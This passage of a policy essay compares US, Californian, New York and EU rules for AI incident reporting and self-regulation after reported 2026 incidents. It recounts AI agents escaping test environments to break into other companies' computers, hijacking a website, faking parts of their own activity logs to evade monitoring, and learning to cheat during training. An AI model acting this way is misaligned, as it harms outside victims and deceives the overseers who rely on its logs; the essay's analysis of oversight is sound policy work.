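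It is hard to regard developers' giving the government access to their models as voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which limit what American companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. Any developer that now refuses the government access to a model has to wonder whether the same will happen to it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

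The framework would reportedly limit company staff's access to a model during the review. This rule is better than anything in SB 53 because it would restrict a developer's internal use of the model as well as its sale. But officials want to review models that are nearly ready to launch, so the rule would usually take effect too late to prevent break-ins during tests.

### One break-in, five sets of rules

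Suppose a developer discovers that one of its models has left its test environment and entered another company's computers. The model hurt nobody, but the other company lost a few million dollars. Something like this happened to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2026.

| Rules | What the developer must report, and to whom | Deadline | Cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own policy | Usually nothing to outsiders | None | Bad publicity if someone finds out |
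| White House Accord | The problem, to a committee of its own board | None | None stated |
| SB 53 | Probably nothing | 15 days, if the incident counts | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Probably nothing | 72 hours, if the incident counts | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably a serious incident, to the EU's AI Office | Five days | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover |

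Companies wrote their safety frameworks for catastrophes, so this break-in would fall outside them and the developer would decide whether to disclose it. OpenAI went public after Hugging Face had noticed and announced the attack, when silence would already have been risky. Anthropic's disclosure is more impressive, because at least two of the victims hadn't noticed the break-ins. But companies don't always come forward. In September, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, Reuters tied OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website.

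Under the Accord, the developer has promised that its models won't do this and that a board committee will hear about problems and make sure staff fix them. It hasn't promised to tell the victim, the government or the public. It could therefore conceal the break-in and still comply with every part of the Accord except the promise not to hack.

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or injury, caused either by the model escaping control or by someone getting hold of its weights. The third requires a catastrophe, with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless the developer was running a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

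Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". The law excludes tests designed to bring out deception. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, which the exclusion does not cover, although KQED reports that it expressly does. METR's report, published after Snow testified, found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The attorney general could argue that this was deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring, but would still have to show a higher risk of catastrophe.

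If the model had entered a hospital's computers and shut down equipment, injuring one patient, the developer would certainly have had to tell the state within 15 days. If lives were still in danger, it would have had 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The model's behaviour could be identical in both cases, so a reporting rule that depends on whose computers it happened to reach is a bad way to collect early warnings.

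The 15 days also begin only when the developer discovers the incident. Anthropic discovered its January break-in in August, and would have met the deadline by reporting it that week. A developer can therefore avoid a deadline by never searching its records. New York's version is a little stricter. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, the 72 hours begin once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, so it can't wait until the end of a long investigation to report.

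Even a report to the state wouldn't tell the public much, because SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. California does require companies to disclose data breaches, so a company breached by a runaway model could have to announce it publicly without the model's developer having to do the same.

The EU's rules are the most demanding. The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The accompanying code of practice sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health or property. A developer could argue that a break-in wasn't serious, or that the Act doesn't cover a model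 it never offered in Europe. OpenAI could have tried the second argument, because it never planned to release the research model behind most of the attack.

A large company faces a much higher maximum fine in the EU than in California. Suppose a developer with a yearly turnover of $20 billion would avoid $50 million in delays and lost sales by hiding a break-in, and has a one-in-five chance of being caught. In California the expected fine would be at most $200,000, even if the state's law covered the incident. In the EU it could be $120 million, because the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or $600 million. Even if the Commission imposed half the maximum, the expected fine would be $60 million, more than the developer would save. However, the Commission has had the power to impose these fines only since August, and it is not yet clear how readily it will use it.

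California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies on 18 September to develop AI safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). A spokesperson for Newsom said that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". But the law's yearly review covers only which models and developers count as frontier, not what counts as an incident, so the legislature would probably have to close this gap itself.

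Newsom vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required yearly outside audits of the leading companies' safety practices and a way to shut their models down. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. A yearly auditor might easily have missed a message board that agents used for a few weeks, but could have asked why OpenAI wasn't monitoring its tests properly, which two employees had already complained about.

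### Forms between promise and statute

Several arrangements are meant to combine the industry's knowledge and speed with an enforcer's power to punish. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules, inspects brokers, and can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and approves its rules. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can end a firm's business.

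An AI body would need mandatory membership, so that developers couldn't leave when they disliked a rule, and supervision by an agency, so that its largest members couldn't write the rules to suit themselves. The nuclear industry's inspectors have this kind of backing from a regulator.

Independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice with advice from companies and civil society groups, and the Commission approved it. Signing is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act still applies to both.

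California has chosen to regulate AI auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes two laws that Governor Newsom signed in 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. Private firms can still do the audits, but the state has a say in who is fit to do them.

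A government can also enforce promises that it didn't write. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public, which may include a company that announces a safeguard and doesn't provide it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks that this makes the White House Accord partly enforceable. The process is slow, though, because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It has to obtain an order against the company, and can seek a fine if the company later breaks it. Facebook agreed to such an order on privacy in 2012, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating it.

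The FTC's power also depends on how clear the promise was. The signers of the Accord promised "robust" controls, so a company whose controls failed could say they had been robust until then. A precise promise, such as Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, would be much easier to enforce. A company worried about the FTC therefore has the same incentive to be vague as one worried about SB 53.

Lawsuits over harm don't depend on promises. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The state doesn't need to show 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage to argue this. The e-mails in which two employees warned executives about poor monitoring would be useful evidence if the court sees them, because they suggest that somebody foresaw trouble. Civil suits also fit these cases better than criminal charges,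 because American law against hacking is mainly about people who break in on purpose, and OpenAI never meant its agents to attack anyone.

Liability has the opposite weakness to SB 53, because it works for damage of a few million dollars, which a company can pay for and will want to avoid repeating, but is nearly useless against a catastrophe that no company could pay for. A sensible system would probably use lawsuits for harms like the Hugging Face attack and inspection in advance for the worst dangers. Lawsuits would be more effective if developers had to report these smaller break-ins, since a victim who doesn't know whose model attacked it can't sue.

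### The case against leaving it to companies

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, and Blair Levin argued in Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* (2024) that voluntary codes were commendable but inadequate. Without enforceable standards that apply to everyone, they expected a "race to the bottom" in which some companies cut corners for profit and leave the rest of society to bear the consequences. Wheeler returned to the subject in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, after the events of summer 2026.

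Defenders of self-regulation can answer that uniform standards are only useful if someone knows what to put in them. Amodei gave this as Anthropic's reason for supporting only transparency laws until recently. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly how the risks would appear, so an early law could have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. SB 53 is some evidence for this, because its drafters planned for mass deaths but not for the break-ins. But a regulator that can update its rules, like New York's new office, would solve much of this problem, which having no law would not do.

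In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) responds to Amodei's comparison of evaluators to bank examiners by arguing that bank examiners are there only because the government requires it and backs the requirement with heavy fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and Karpf predicts that an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job there.

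Karpf expects the result to resemble the relationship between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved misleading accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001. He blames such failures on a lack of government enforcement. But American law already required companies like Enron to have their accounts audited, and that was not enough. Enron chose and paid its own auditor, and Andersen also earned large consulting fees from it. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board that inspects the auditors of listed companies. A law that merely required AI companies to hire auditors could have the same weakness as the rules that applied to Enron, and California's registry is at least a step towards avoiding it.

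### The case for self-regulation

The Cato Institute likes the Accord because companies can adapt their controls as models change, and auditors may find a flaw before it causes harm. It also thinks the audits would help courts distinguish an honest accident from recklessness. It favours letting companies choose auditors who have no government licence, because licensing can be slow and can keep out newcomers. But Enron's freedom to choose its auditor served it badly. Licensing auditors would be much less intrusive than licensing models, and would leave companies just as free to change their controls.

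Cato admits that the Accord has gaps. A new laboratory that hasn't signed it faces no clear consequence for ignoring it, and small companies had no part in writing it. The Accord also doesn't specify which agency judges companies' controls or whether a good audit protects them from prosecution. The penalty might be a fine or something closer to a ban, like the export controls imposed on Anthropic. Cato worries that the executive branch could punish companies almost at will, and cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude.

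These are good objections, but most of them support a statute. A published law would state the offence, the penalty and who decides, and would let a company challenge the decision in court. It would restrain the government as well as the developers. Cato's fear of arbitrary power is a reason to oppose badly defined laws, but the arrangement of June 2026 shows that a government can also use its power arbitrarily when there is hardly any AI law.

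Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. David Sacks welcomed the Accord, and he suspects Anthropic of promoting fear to get rules that hurt its competitors. His suspicion would be a better argument for self-regulation if the administration had let companies regulate themselves. But it blocked two models and negotiated a secret framework with the largest companies, and smaller laboratories now worry that customers will prefer models with the government's approval.

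City Journal, a conservative magazine, calls self-regulation the best prospect for sensible measures. It points out that people have feared powerful new industries before, and quotes an 1881 article complaining that the railways had outgrown the government. The example is awkward for its case, because six years later Congress created a commission to regulate the railways. Critics of regulation can still use the example, since many historians and economists have argued that the commission came to protect the railways from competition, the danger Sacks describes.

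California's SB 1047 originally included a new state body to set and enforce standards, but the bill changed dramatically after the industry opposed it. CEPA's *A high voltage vision to regulate AI* argues from this that a self-regulatory model could be politically acceptable in Washington when a California-style regulator wouldn't be. That was a reasonable forecast at the time, but the attacks of summer 2026 and the November elections have probably made strong legislation easier to pass. A body like FINRA would also need an act of Congress anyway to make membership compulsory.

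### Who shapes the law

OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it asked the state to make the law stricter by requiring companies to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to protect their systems better throughout development. These requirements would address what went wrong in July much better than SB 53 does.

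Regulation would also be expensive. OpenAI said that its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said that such costs could become a "moat" that protects established companies from newer ones. OpenAI had argued similarly against regulation a year earlier, writing that large firms could absorb the costs of compliance but "early-stage teams often cannot". Kimura also thought that the rules might be necessary, and their threshold of $500 million in revenue already spares most start-ups.

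Companies can also shape a law by weakening it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. This kind of influence is probably more common than using regulation to keep out competitors, but it gets less attention because the result is the absence of a rule.

In November, Amodei listed five principles for a federal law. They go further than his June proposal, which was modelled on aircraft testing and would have let the government block a release over four risks. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes what each principle would involve.

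| Principle | What companies would have to do | Nearest thing in force in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess advanced models before training them or using them internally | SB 53's frameworks and summaries |
| Testing and auditing | Submit to independent tests, with a government able to block unsafe models | The unpublished federal review |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders access like an employee's | Agreements that companies have signed voluntarily |
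| Speed limit on self-improvement | Possibly wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next | Anthropic's own 14-day rule |
| Pacing the frontier | Meet safety thresholds before making models more capable | Nothing |

The principles that apply before release are the most relevant to the events of 2026. A regulator that certifies finished models, as aviation authorities certify aircraft, would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test. Risk assessments before internal use and on-site evaluators might have helped.

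Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, because they would make rivals adopt what it already does. This is partly right. Anthropic already has evaluators inside, so a law requiring them would put little burden on it and much more on a company without them. But a wait of 60 to 90 days would be at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has accepted, and it would hurt a company near the front more than one far behind. Karpf also says that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, though Amodei had asked for mandatory testing and a government veto three months before Karpf wrote.

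A law that binds a company's rivals isn't suspicious in itself, since binding them makes it safe for any one company to slow down. It is more telling whether the law would burden the company backing it, and whether it leaves out something that company would dislike. Amodei's principles include no ban on superintelligence, which a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would impose. Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. He may well be right, but a company worth more than a trillion dollars would have trouble concluding otherwise, so Congress should hear the argument from people with less at stake.

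The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan sponsors, would put oversight in a civilian agency instead of the national security services. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, the training stage in which OpenAI's models learned to cheat. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) calls for rules that give civil society and the people affected by AI a voice.

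Whichever bill passes, the government will need people who understand frontier models, and there are few of them. For example, one writer of *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has gone to the California office that receives incident reports. Experts who hope to work for a company may hesitate to offend it. Hassabis's model has an advantage here, because FINRA is funded by fees from its members and doesn't have to follow government pay scales. An AI body with the same freedom could offer salaries closer to the companies' own, as long as a public agency had the final say on its rules.
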